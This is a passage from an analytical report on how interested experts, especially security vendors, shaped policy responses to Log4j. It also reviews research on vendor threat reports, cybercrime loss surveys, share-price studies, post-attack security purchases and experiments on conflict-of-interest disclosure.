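One explanation was that open-source software in general was to blame. Senator Gary Peters opened a hearing on 8 February 2022 by describing flaws in software, including freely available code, as a serious threat to national security (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, 2023). Arkin told the senators it was wrong to treat open source as uniquely risky. Cisco uses a lot of open-source software, so he had a reason to defend it.

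Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said his team had catalogued more than 160 attacks and disclosed flaws in software supply chains over 11 years, of which 41, about a quarter, involved open-source code. That share does not suggest that open source is the main problem, but judging whether it is safer than other software would also require knowing how much of the world's software is open source.

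In a second account, the problem was the lack of component lists, known as SBOMs. This fits Log4j much better than it fitted SolarWinds, because finding the component was the hardest part of the response. A complete SBOM for every product would have told a hospital which of its systems contained Log4j. But the board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j with one. The lists often left out version numbers or described components inconsistently, so computers could not search them reliably. The board still recommended that developers supply and improve them.

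In the third account, the fault lay with companies that used free code without helping to maintain it. Senator Alex Padilla asked all four witnesses at the hearing about this "free-rider problem". Arkin replied that companies already had enough incentive to contribute, an answer that implied no new costs for Cisco. Jen Miller-Osborn of Palo Alto Networks did not address contributions and recommended stronger defences such as zero trust, which her company sells. Herr said industry could do more but already did far more than the federal government.

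David Nalley, Apache's president, told Senator Padilla that Apache gives its software away without obliging users to contribute, and that "enlightened self-interest" would persuade companies to help. Saying this instead of asking for money was less contrary to Apache's interests than it sounds, because Apache measures its success by how widely people use its software and relies on corporate sponsors. Criticising those companies in front of the Senate could have done Apache more harm than good.

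Volkan Yazıcı, a Log4j maintainer, complained on Twitter that people were attacking the team for unpaid work and for a feature its members disliked but had kept so that older programs would still run. Another maintainer, Ralph Goers, had a full-time job as a software architect and worked on Log4j in his spare time. Members of the team told the board that open-source developers often work this way and choose tasks that suit their interests and skills, which may not include security.

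The board largely accepted their account. It concluded that a reviewer with the right experience could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers did not have the resources for such a review. Apache's developers said automated tests would have missed the flaw, but a thorough audit might have found it.

Funding the maintainers might not have solved the problem. In 2016, researchers showed at a major security conference how attackers could abuse the Java feature behind the flaw. Thousands of companies, many with professional security staff, were already shipping Log4j by then, but none publicly reported the danger in Log4j before Alibaba's engineer did. This strengthens the free-rider account, because the companies best able to check the code had left the job to people with far less time and money.

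The board made 19 recommendations, which Uren (2022), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, summed up as "Make Better Software!" They drew on all three accounts and also included better training, inventories and incident reporting.

### The FTC's threat and the White House meeting

On 4 January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned that it would use its "full legal authority" against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to address the Log4j vulnerability. It reminded them that Equifax had agreed to pay $700 million. Such guidance was rare, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Patch Your Systems! Log4j Vulnerability Sparks a Warning From the FTC* (2022).

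Security vendors welcomed the FTC's warning. Yoran responded "About time. Hallelujah!" in Security Buyer's *Tenable CEO expresses relief at FTC warning*. Yorra of Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, wrote in *FTC Warning in Wake of Log4j* that fixing known flaws was "now a legal obligation". That was misleading, because the warning was a blog post, which cannot create a legal duty. The FTC was describing how it would apply existing laws, as it had already done with Equifax.

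The warning fails the four-part test as evidence of vendors' influence. Yoran's comments came first, but the warning contained nothing found only in them, no document links the two, and the Equifax case explains it better. Vendors mainly helped to spread the warning and made it sound stricter than it was. It may still have done some good, as the board heard anecdotal reports, through CISA, that it had prompted many companies to act.

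Part of the warning can be traced to the press. The FTC wrote that volunteers often lack the resources to maintain critical software, and the warning's only footnote cites a December *MIT Technology Review* article about who pays to fix free code. The article came first, the idea was specific and the citation documents the link. But the FTC only promised to "consider" the problem, so the article influenced the wording of a blog post without changing anyone's legal duties.

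Nine days later officials met 15 outside organisations to discuss open-source security. Twelve were companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and only three were nonprofits: the Apache Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation and its Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) (White House, 2022). Apache said afterwards that companies which use and ship open-source code should help improve it, and that officials also needed to hear from individual contributors. Akamai (2022), which sells security services, wanted government and industry to prioritise tools that show where organisations use open source.

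The participants discussed how to prevent flaws, how to find them, and how to distribute fixes faster. Lists of software components were part of the third topic. President Biden's order of May 2021 had already called for these lists, so Log4j may have strengthened the case for them but did not create it.

### Money for open source

In May 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a plan to spend about $150 million over two years on training, code audits, better component lists and other work. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged a little over $30 million, about a fifth of the total. The whole plan would have cost about $75 million a year, half of one percent of the $15 billion Cisco alone had earned from software the year before.

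OpenSSF was an interested expert, since it proposed to coordinate much of the work. Its plan followed the White House meeting directly, and the board later endorsed parts of the plan. But the idea predated the Log4j vulnerability. The Linux Foundation had set up a fund for neglected open-source projects after Heartbleed in 2014, and OpenSSF itself dated from 2020. The vulnerability gave OpenSSF a chance to ask for much more money, and it received a fraction of what it requested. Germany's publicly financed Sovereign Tech Fund separately began paying for work on Log4j in 2023.

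Paying for maintenance means asking powerful companies for money, and each of them benefits even if only the others pay. Stone's theory would predict this weakness.

### New laws in Washington and Brussels

Peters and the committee's senior Republican, Rob Portman, used the Log4j hearing to promote a bill requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. They had introduced the latest version the day before, but the committee had already approved the reporting requirement. Congress passed the requirement in March 2022. Log4j was a good argument for the law because nobody could say how many organisations attackers had broken into. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February probably added more urgency.

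In September 2022 the same two senators introduced the Securing Open Source Software Act, which would have required CISA to assess the risks of the open-source code that federal agencies use. This bill comes closer to passing the test. In testimony that February, Herr had urged the committee they led to make the government "a better partner" for open-source communities and to improve how it assesses risk, and the bill dealt specifically with those subjects. The senators presented it as a response to Log4j. But they and their staff could have reached the same idea from other advice, and Congress did not pass the bill in 2022 or after its reintroduction in 2023.

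The European Union went further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital parts. Log4j did not prompt the law, which the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced in September 2021, three months before the flaw became public. But the final text, adopted in 2024, deals with the free-rider problem more directly than anything the United States did. A company that sells a product must check the open-source components in it, report any flaws it finds to their maintainers and share its fixes, though it does not have to pay the maintainers.

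Open-source organisations clearly influenced this law. The Commission's draft of September 2022 exempted only free software supplied outside commercial activity, and foundations feared that they would have to meet the same rules as manufacturers. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and others objected in an open letter. The final text created a separate category, the "open-source software steward", with lighter duties and no fines. This closely addressed their earlier objection, and the letter shows how they made their case. The foundations' campaign is the most likely explanation for the change, although legislators may have seen the problem themselves. The foundations were responding more to the draft law than to Log4j, and their campaign began long after the first commentary on Log4j had faded.

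From 11 September 2026, the law requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of its other requirements, including the duty to check components, apply only from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will also have to keep an SBOM, but it only has to cover the components they include directly. Log4j was often several layers deeper, so an SBOM that met the minimum could have missed it.

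## Measurements of threat reports, loss estimates and security spending

The histories of WannaCry, SolarWinds and Log4j trace how particular explanations reached particular officials. They can't show whether security companies' accounts are slanted in the same direction across hundreds of attacks, or how much spending follows an incident. Researchers have studied these questions by counting threat reports, examining how loss estimates were made, and tracking share prices and purchases.

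### Which attacks security companies write about

Security companies regularly publish threat reports, free technical accounts of how particular attackers break in and whom they target. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) gathered all the public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018 that they could find. Companies wrote 629 and independent research centres wrote 71. Only 82 of the company reports (13 percent) discussed threats to civil society, which includes campaign groups, activists and journalists. Of those 82, 22 made these threats their main subject, 30 gave them limited space and 30 mentioned them in passing.

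Companies wrote even less about commercial spyware, hacking tools that some firms sell to governments. Eight of the 629 reports followed its use against particular targets, and two mentioned its use against civil society. Yet Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had detected the servers behind such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

Companies and independent centres also blamed different countries for attacks on civil society. Companies named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of the 40 cases they attributed to a particular country, while independent centres named one of those three in only 6 of 17. The centres' other 11 cases involved governments that did not appear in the company reports, including those of Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia.

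Maschmeyer and his co-authors think paying customers explain most of this. Security companies earn their money from private reports and protection services, and a free report advertises both. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at Kaspersky, described the intended result as "a PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns the industry's respect. A bank that reads how a company analyzed an attack on another bank may hire that company. A small human rights group can't afford to, so a report on attacks against such groups brings in little business.

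Companies could produce the same pattern for commercial reasons, without anyone deciding to leave activists out. They learn about many attacks from their customers' machines and will miss attacks on people who aren't customers. Novelty may matter too. A researcher at one company said a public report "needs to be something unique", and attackers can often get into activists' poorly defended accounts with well-known tricks. Civil society may also make up a fairly small share of victims, but nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare with the 13 percent.

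Two of the paper's case studies help to separate these explanations. In the first, attackers spent about $1,000 on a crude campaign to steal the passwords of Tibetan activists. Citizen Lab reported it, but no company did. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, the company Recorded Future published a thorough report on the same attackers, who were still targeting Tibetans but with more sophisticated methods. The victims were presumably no richer than before, so novelty explains the new interest better than the prospect of sales does.

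In the second case, Trend Micro described a group of attackers as focusing on government, healthcare, transport and high-tech industries. The report's list of technical traces included a web address containing "tibetnews", which the company did not discuss. The address was a clue that the group also targeted Tibetans, though the company's analysts may have overlooked it.

The best check on the companies' reports is their coverage of APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, because researchers have counted some of its targets. Civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one campaign examined by Citizen Lab and 36 percent in another examined by the company SecureWorks. Of 57 company reports on APT28, 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Many of the reports describe whom the group targets in general, and such a summary is misleading if it leaves out a fifth or a third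 of the targets. If each report had instead described a single victim, 15 out of 57 would be about the right number.

The authors have interests of their own. Deibert, one of them, directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the paper's case studies. The paper urges foundations to do more about threats to civil society, but declares no conflict of interest. The authors acknowledge that independent centres favour civil society just as companies neglect it, and that their data cannot prove why companies choose their subjects. They also published the dataset, so others can repeat the count.

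The count of 82 is therefore reliable, and the commercial explanation for it is plausible but unproven. The paper is weaker on consequences, because it argues that skewed reporting misleads policymakers but does not test this. An official could find no errors in any company report and still get a mistaken idea of who is attacked. Maschmeyer and colleagues call this a failure "of omission rather than commission", whereas Brito and Watkins complained about exaggeration.

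### How security companies describe the threat

Andrew Whiting's book *Constructing cybersecurity*, a study of what antivirus companies such as Symantec and McAfee publish, deals more directly with exaggeration. In an article for Manchester University Press, Whiting writes that these companies portrayed the internet as inherently weak and its threats as growing in number, scale, complexity and destructiveness. They borrowed the language of disease and war, and compared possible attacks to Pearl Harbor or 9/11. Because no such catastrophe had happened, they also tried to make one seem credible, often by citing well-known incidents.

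Whiting found that the companies' picture of the threat was close to the one that already dominated politics, which treats cybersecurity as a matter of national security. Whiting gives several reasons. Companies need the threat to stay credible to sell protection, and lay customers easily understand the language of national security. Using it also brings companies closer to officials, who award contracts and invite them onto committees. Governments benefit too, because this framing keeps them in charge of a field where private firms have much of the expertise.

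The similarity doesn't show who influenced whom. Companies may have taught officials to talk this way, or copied the language of a government they hoped to sell to. Companies and officials may also have been describing the same attacks. Whiting works in a tradition that holds that expert language helps create the reality it describes, and so is less concerned with whether threats were growing as fast as the companies said.

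The study is also qualitative. It shows how companies write but not how often they use these images. It does not count which sources journalists quote after an incident, so readers cannot use it to judge how much of this language reaches the public.

### Loss totals that rest on a few answers

Legislators often hear very large figures for the cost of cybercrime. In March 2009 Edward Amoroso, AT&T's chief security officer, told a US Senate committee in written testimony that criminals' revenues were about $1 trillion. A Cisco expert put that year's losses at $560 million. Florêncio and Herley (2011) quote both figures in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* to show how widely the claims differed. They argue that most such estimates come from surveys, which are badly suited to the task.

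Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 people, in a country of 200 million adults, how much they lost to online fraud last year. Each respondent represents 200,000 people, so every dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national estimate. Twenty respondents (2 percent) say they were victims, and 19 of them report losing $200 each. The table shows how the national estimate changes with the twentieth victim's reported loss.

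| Loss the twentieth victim reports | National estimate | Share that comes from this one answer |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.8 billion | 5% |
| $5,000 | $1.76 billion | 57% |
| $50,000 | $10.76 billion | 93% |

If the twentieth victim lost $5,000 and someone typed an extra zero, the estimate of national losses is $9 billion too high. Underreporting can't offset this error, because nobody can report a loss below zero. A victim who forgets a $200 loss lowers the estimate by only $40 million.

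In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and estimated the losses at $15.6 billion. It had excluded two answers that looked wrong and would have added $37.3 billion. With them, the estimate would have been about $53 billion, which would not have stood out beside the commission's estimates of $47 billion for 2004 and $54 billion for 2008. The agreement between those two estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate, although this doesn't prove that they contained similar errors.

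Loss estimates can depend on very few survey answers. One survey of 4,000 people found that 4.25 percent had suffered identity theft, and that 1.7 percent of those had lost their details to fake emails or websites. Any estimate of the losses from such fraud would therefore be based on about three people. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If they are five times as likely to respond as everyone else, a survey of a rare crime will find about five times too many of them. And if 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent make up losses, as many as half of the reported losses may be fictional.

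All of these problems can push an estimate up, but a survey can also produce one that is too low. When a few people suffer most of the losses, a sample of 1,000 will often miss them all. Florêncio and Herley show this with American wealth. The richest 0.01 percent own about 11 percent of the total, but a sample of 1,000 has only a one in ten chance of including any of them. If a $10 billion loss estimate is unreliable, then the true loss is unknown and could be higher or lower.

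Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which has reasons to want cybercrime to look smaller, since criminals exploit its software, and bigger, since it sells protection. Their employer's interests hardly matter here, because anyone can check the arithmetic. They concluded that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the surveys they examined. Their colleague Adam Shostack, who later co-authored the Harvard workshop report, had already reached a similar view in a book. In a 2011 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, he largely agreed with them but wanted to make "a small exception" for some surveys.

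The paper also proposes a simple check: comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the victim in the middle. In one 2007 phishing survey, the average was $857 and the median $200. A gap that wide means a few respondents account for most of the total. Florêncio and Herley would discard any estimate published without a median or some similar measure.

### Counting each crime separately

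In February 2011, Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated for the British government that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year. Detica put companies' share at £21 billion, lost through espionage and stolen business secrets. Many experts and journalists disbelieved the £27 billion figure, and the Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked a group of academics what was known about the real cost.

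*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) considers each type of crime separately and uses the best existing data the researchers could find, instead of surveying people about their losses. For online card fraud, for example, it starts with the banks' trade association's figure of £135 million for 2010. It treats this as a minimum because banks sometimes refuse to compensate customers, and those losses don't appear in the banks' records.

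"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separates what criminals earn, what victims lose, what society loses when people stop trusting online services, and what everybody spends on defence. These amounts can differ enormously. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam.

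Anderson and colleagues marked which of their figures were probably too high, too low or very uncertain, and refused to add them up because they expected people to quote a total without its caveats. Some of the figures are little better than guesses. For example, the researchers put companies' general spending on defence at $10 billion worldwide but warned that "only the order of magnitude is probably right". Many of the global figures are British ones multiplied by 20, because Britain has about 5 percent of the world's economy.

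*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) concluded that society should spend less on products such as antivirus software and more on catching criminals. It estimated that the world spent $3.4 billion a year on antivirus software and $400 million on policing cybercrime. Most of the same researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and reached much the same conclusion. In *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they wrote that most cybercriminals still "operate with impunity".

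The researchers' own results became starker when summarised. In the 2012 paper, criminals earned perhaps a couple of dollars per citizen each year from the new kinds of cybercrime, and the indirect and defence costs were at least ten times that. The 2019 abstract gives tens of cents for the crimes and tens of dollars for defence, or roughly 100 to 1. A slide presentation by one of the researchers (Clayton, 2020) puts the crimes at 10 cents a person and defence at about $100, or 1,000 to 1. The figures are rough and cover somewhat different categories, so they don't flatly contradict one another. But the ratio on the slide is about 100 times the one in the 2012 paper's conclusion, so somebody who saw only the slide would think the waste was much worse.

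None of these ratios can show that defence spending is too high. People may spend more on locks than burglars steal, but burglars would steal more if there were no locks. Judging whether spending is too high would require knowing how much harm the last billion dollars prevented, which nobody has measured. The argument for more policing is stronger, because an arrest protects everyone the criminal would have attacked, while antivirus software mainly protects the person who buys it.

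### What share prices can and cannot show

If security vendors benefit from incidents, their share prices should rise when another organization suffers a breach. An event study tests this by comparing a share's price change around the date of the breach with the change expected from the wider market's movement. For example, if a share normally moves by the same percentage as the market, but rises 3 percent when the market rises 1 percent, its "abnormal return" is 2 percentage points.

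*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies that announced a breach lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days, or $1.65 billion per breach. Companies that develop security technology gained an average of 1.36 percent over the same two days, or $1.06 billion. These gains are direct evidence that investors expect security vendors to profit from other companies' breaches.

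Later work makes the result look less certain. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant loss for breached companies, either overall or after separating the breaches by type, company and period. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Marechal, Celeny and colleagues) studied incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no significant abnormal returns across the market after correcting for two problems. Prices swing more than usual around news of an incident, so an ordinary test can mistake a random swing for an effect. Shares also often move together, so ten security companies whose shares rise on the same day provide much less evidence than ten independent rises would.

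Both later studies are about companies that suffered incidents, so neither directly contradicts the gain for vendors. Still, the second problem should affect vendors at least as much, since a single piece of news can move the whole industry. The 1.36 percent figure also dates from when the industry was much smaller, and it may no longer hold.

After WannaCry, cybersecurity vendors' shares rose. Shen's *These Cybersecurity Stocks Are Beating the WannaCry Ransomware Hackers* (2017) reported that the five largest companies in a fund of cybersecurity shares gained $5.9 billion in early trading on the following Monday. According to Washington Technology's *Wall Street eyes cyber stocks in wake of Wannacry attack* (2017), the fund opened 3 percent higher, at $31.00, and closed at $30.68, which means it finished the day up about 2 percent. Neither article adjusts for how the rest of the market moved.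 *Cybercrime in Europe*, a proper event study of WannaCry and the Petya attack that followed it, found that WannaCry had little effect on share prices, but it examined European companies affected by the attacks, not vendors.

A rising share price shows that investors expect higher profits, not that customers have bought anything. Investors also listen to interested experts. *The Case for Cybersecurity Stocks After the WannaCry Virus* (24/7 Wall St., 2017) quoted the investment bank Oppenheimer, which said that large attacks, such as the one on the retailer Target in 2013, had led to a "fear-driven" period of buying, and that WannaCry could be a "wake-up call" for organisations that had put off reviewing their security. Investment banks earn money when clients trade shares, so the forecast needs checking against later sales.

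Even a perfectly measured gain in security companies' share prices would not show that vendors' commentary caused it. WannaCry began on a Friday, and by Monday morning share prices reflected the attack itself, a weekend of expert comment and guesses about how governments would respond. An event study measures their combined effect. Investors might have bought the same shares without any comment from vendors, because locked computers in hospitals were reason enough to expect more spending on security.

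### What companies buy after an attack

Purchases are better evidence than share prices. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) examines 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020. The researchers matched each with an organisation of similar size in the same line of business that had not disclosed one. They used a commercial database to identify the security products every organisation used in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022, after them.

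The researchers then compared how much each group had changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The five functions in the table come from NIST's security framework: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering. The core products are firewalls, login controls, protection for individual computers and systems that analyse security logs.

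| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Extra growth if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Product categories, out of 12 | 1.87 to 4.31 | 2.01 to 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Core categories, out of 4 | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the one for the 12 categories is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.1 to 1.7. Attacked organisations also moved towards larger vendors with wider product ranges. They seemed to add about 1.5 more products each in total, but that difference could be due to chance.

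The study counts products rather than dollars, so it doesn't measure how much budgets grew. Hajizada and colleagues cite two papers that come closer to measuring spending. Bana et al. (2025) found that companies hire more IT and security staff after a breach. Wang et al. (2025) found that breached companies spend more on IT relative to their size but start fewer new IT projects, which suggests that some of the effort displaces other work.

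This is good evidence that vendors, especially large ones, gain customers from attacks, but much weaker evidence about the effect of commentary. An organisation whose files have just been locked knows that ransomware is dangerous without reading an expert's comments in a newspaper. It also gets private advice from insurers, lawyers and incident responders, and some responders earn sales fees on the software they install.

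If public commentary has a large effect on spending, it is more likely to show up among the organisations that were not attacked. Difference-in-differences subtracts changes common to attacked and unattacked organisations, so it would remove any effect of commentary that everybody heard. The unattacked organisations' average number of security products doubled, from 2.46 in 2018 to 5.11 in 2022. Those four years included SolarWinds, Log4j, President Biden's order and the pandemic, which sent many employees home to work on their own networks. The database also changed how it classified products, which may account for part of the increase.

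Earlier research suggests other reasons why organisations buy security products. Hajizada and his co-authors cite a survey of Finnish security managers, who tended to buy what others were buying, and a study that found many purchases were made to meet legal and contractual obligations. Commentary could influence purchases in either case, by persuading the first few buyers or by helping to create the obligations. A database of installed products isn't enough to show whether this happened, and it doesn't record what vendors spent on lobbying for rules that would require their products.

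Sales that benefit vendors can also benefit customers. In 2022 only about 2 percent of the sites in the database had products for all five functions, so many buyers were filling real gaps. Gandal and Moore, who co-wrote the paper, cite a 2023 study with Gandal as lead author, which found that organisations that had already adopted security products were less likely to suffer a data breach.

A direct test of whether expert commentary affects security spending would compare incidents that did similar damage but drew very different amounts of comment, perhaps because one happened during an election or a war. Researchers could then track security purchases by organisations that neither incident affected. If those organisations bought about as much after the incident that drew little comment as after the one that drew a lot, the commentary probably made little difference to their spending.

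## Experiments on interested advice, with comparisons from medicine and television news

Experiments allow a closer comparison of interested and disinterested advice than real events do, since nobody can rerun the SolarWinds hearing with disinterested witnesses to see whether Congress would have acted differently. Researchers randomly divide people into groups, change one thing about the advice each group hears, such as whether the adviser admits to a conflict of interest, and compare what the groups do. A large difference between the groups probably comes from that one change. The experiments are less realistic, though, because most participants have been students or members of the public deciding about small sums.

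### Advisers who earned more from high guesses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, in which students guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between about $10 and $27. Some of the 147 students were advisers, who examined each jar closely, knew that its value was between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggestion. The others, the estimators, read a suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made their own guess.

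Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the pay scales. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value and nothing for a guess off by more than $5. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they too wanted the guess to be accurate. The other advisers earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. Some of the estimators they advised did not know this, while others read in large bold type that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was.

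A second experiment, with 261 participants, used four houses near the university that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers with a conflict to disclose had to write the disclosure by hand.

| Average | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
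| Coins: estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Coins: estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: estimator's guess | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made the advice worse in both experiments. Advisers with a conflict privately valued the houses at about $203,000 on average. They suggested about $31,000 more than that when the conflict was hidden, and about $52,000 more when they had to disclose it. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, by about $14,000, but the advice had gone up by about $19,000. These estimators earned roughly a third less than those who didn't know about the conflict.

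Cain suggests two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect listeners to discount their advice and exaggerate to compensate, like the consultant in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Unlike the consultant's client, the estimators knew only which way their advisers leaned. They had not seen the advisers' pay scale, so they could not work out how much to subtract.

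The evidence that disclosure leads advisers to exaggerate is stronger than the evidence about how it affects the people they advise. In the coin experiment, the drop in estimators' earnings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Students also tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice sometimes moved a guess closer to the truth. The house experiment, which the same researchers published in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), largely avoided this problem. The drop in earnings was significant there, though the rise in guesses could still have been due to chance. When another researcher, Sunita Sah, later repeated the house experiment, disclosure again led advisers to exaggerate more but had little clear effect on the guesses. The two sets of results combined showed that disclosure cost estimators money.

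A number can influence people even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone trying to raise or lower their answer. The warnings made no significant difference, and students' answers still shifted towards the suggested numbers. An official who rightly distrusts the $100 billion estimate for SolarWinds may therefore still settle on too high a figure, unless staff have made their own estimate first.

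### Pressure to comply, and disclosure as a credential

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they don't trust. For *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 people in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger, who chose between two dice rolls for prizes. Roll A had better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a pilot study preferred it. Some advisers would get their own roll only if the stranger chose roll B.

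When these advisers recommended B without mentioning their interest, 53 percent of choosers took it. When the advisers disclosed their interest, 81 percent did, although the choosers could see every prize and trusted the advice less. The choosers said they wanted to help the adviser and would have felt uncomfortable refusing. The difference grew when the prizes were worth more than twice as much, with 36 percent taking B without disclosure and 82 percent with it.

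*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a similar result from a ferry to Connecticut. A man offered more than 250 passengers a choice of rewards for filling in a survey: $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he gave no advice, 8 percent chose the ticket. The share was 20 percent when he recommended the ticket, and 42 percent when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it.

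This pressure depends largely on the adviser's presence. In another version of the dice experiment, compliance was 52 percent when choosers learned of the conflict from the researchers and 84 percent when they learned of it from the adviser. When choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left, compliance fell from 88 percent to 50 percent.

A newspaper reader is therefore unlikely to feel this pressure. Legislators who hear a witness in public usually decide later, with staff, so they should feel little of it too. The experiment is more relevant to a hospital manager whose network is down and who is sitting opposite an incident responder whose firm earns a commission on the software it recommends. Even then, a purchase of that size would usually need someone else's approval, which gives the manager time and an excuse to refuse.

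Disclosure sometimes increases trust. Sah and two colleagues examined recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men they had early prostate cancer, for which surgery and radiation have similar survival rates. Among patients whose surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery, 71 percent had surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others. Surgeons who admit a bias may differ in other ways, so the researchers also ran a randomised experiment in which about 450 men watched videos of an actor playing the surgeon. In the experiment, 74 percent of the men who heard the disclosure chose surgery, compared with 65 percent of the others, a much smaller difference. The men who heard the disclosure had more confidence in the surgeon's expertise, and this explained their choices.

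Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found the same thing with a blog post about a website for apartment hunters. Readers found the post more persuasive when a note revealed that the website had paid for it, but less so if the researchers first asked them to write down their thoughts about the note. Fewer than half of those who had seen the note could recall it.

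This matters for security news, where the words that reveal a speaker's interest often also state their credentials. Describing a speaker as "the chief executive of a cybersecurity company" discloses the conflict, but a hurried reader may notice only the expertise. Legislative staff who prepare a briefing on a witness are more like the readers who had to think about the note.

### When disclosure improves advice

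Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports three experiments with real money in which advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could report having none. A security consultant can avoid a conflict by turning down sales commissions, but a vendor's chief executive would have to resign.

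The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers believed that clients came first, and increased it where they believed self-interest was normal. Doctors have a strong norm of putting patients first. Incident responders owe a similar duty to the client who hired them, but a vendor commenting on somebody else's breach has no such client.

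In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Interested experts on security mostly believe what they say, so a listener looking for deliberate lies will usually find none. Cain has an obvious stake in this argument because he became known for the opposite result, but the objection is reasonable.

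### Fictional attacks and public opinion

Other experiments have tested whether frightening accounts of cyberattacks change what people want governments to do. *Cyberattacks, cyber threats, and attitudes toward cybersecurity policies* (2021), by Snider, Shandler and colleagues, describes an experiment with 1,022 Israelis that used simulated television reports of attacks on national infrastructure. The reports increased support for strict security rules by making people feel more threatened. Reports of deadly attacks increased support for making the government warn citizens about attacks, while reports of attacks that killed nobody increased support for official oversight.

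Shandler, Gross and colleagues ran similar experiments with 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel for *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021). Only deadly cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation, and anger explained this better than fear did. The WannaCry, SolarWinds and Log4j attacks are not known to have killed anyone directly, so commentary on them probably raised support for retaliation less than a fictional deadly attack does.

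These experiments support the idea that how an attack is described influences which remedy people prefer. They varied the attack but not the speaker, so they cannot show whether a vendor's account would have more or less effect than a neutral one. They also measured opinions straight after a single report, whereas a minister hears competing accounts for months and has to fund the chosen remedy.

Some critics think alarming language discourages people from preparing. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) argues that it leads to fear instead and distracts from ransomware and basic precautions. The London think tank published the piece, which offered no measurements, after newspapers reported that a British minister, Pat McFadden, would warn that Russia was ready to "cripple Britain". The Israeli experiment suggests that fear can increase support for new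 rules, but supporting a rule is different from installing a patch, so both claims could be true.

### Company-funded research and its readers

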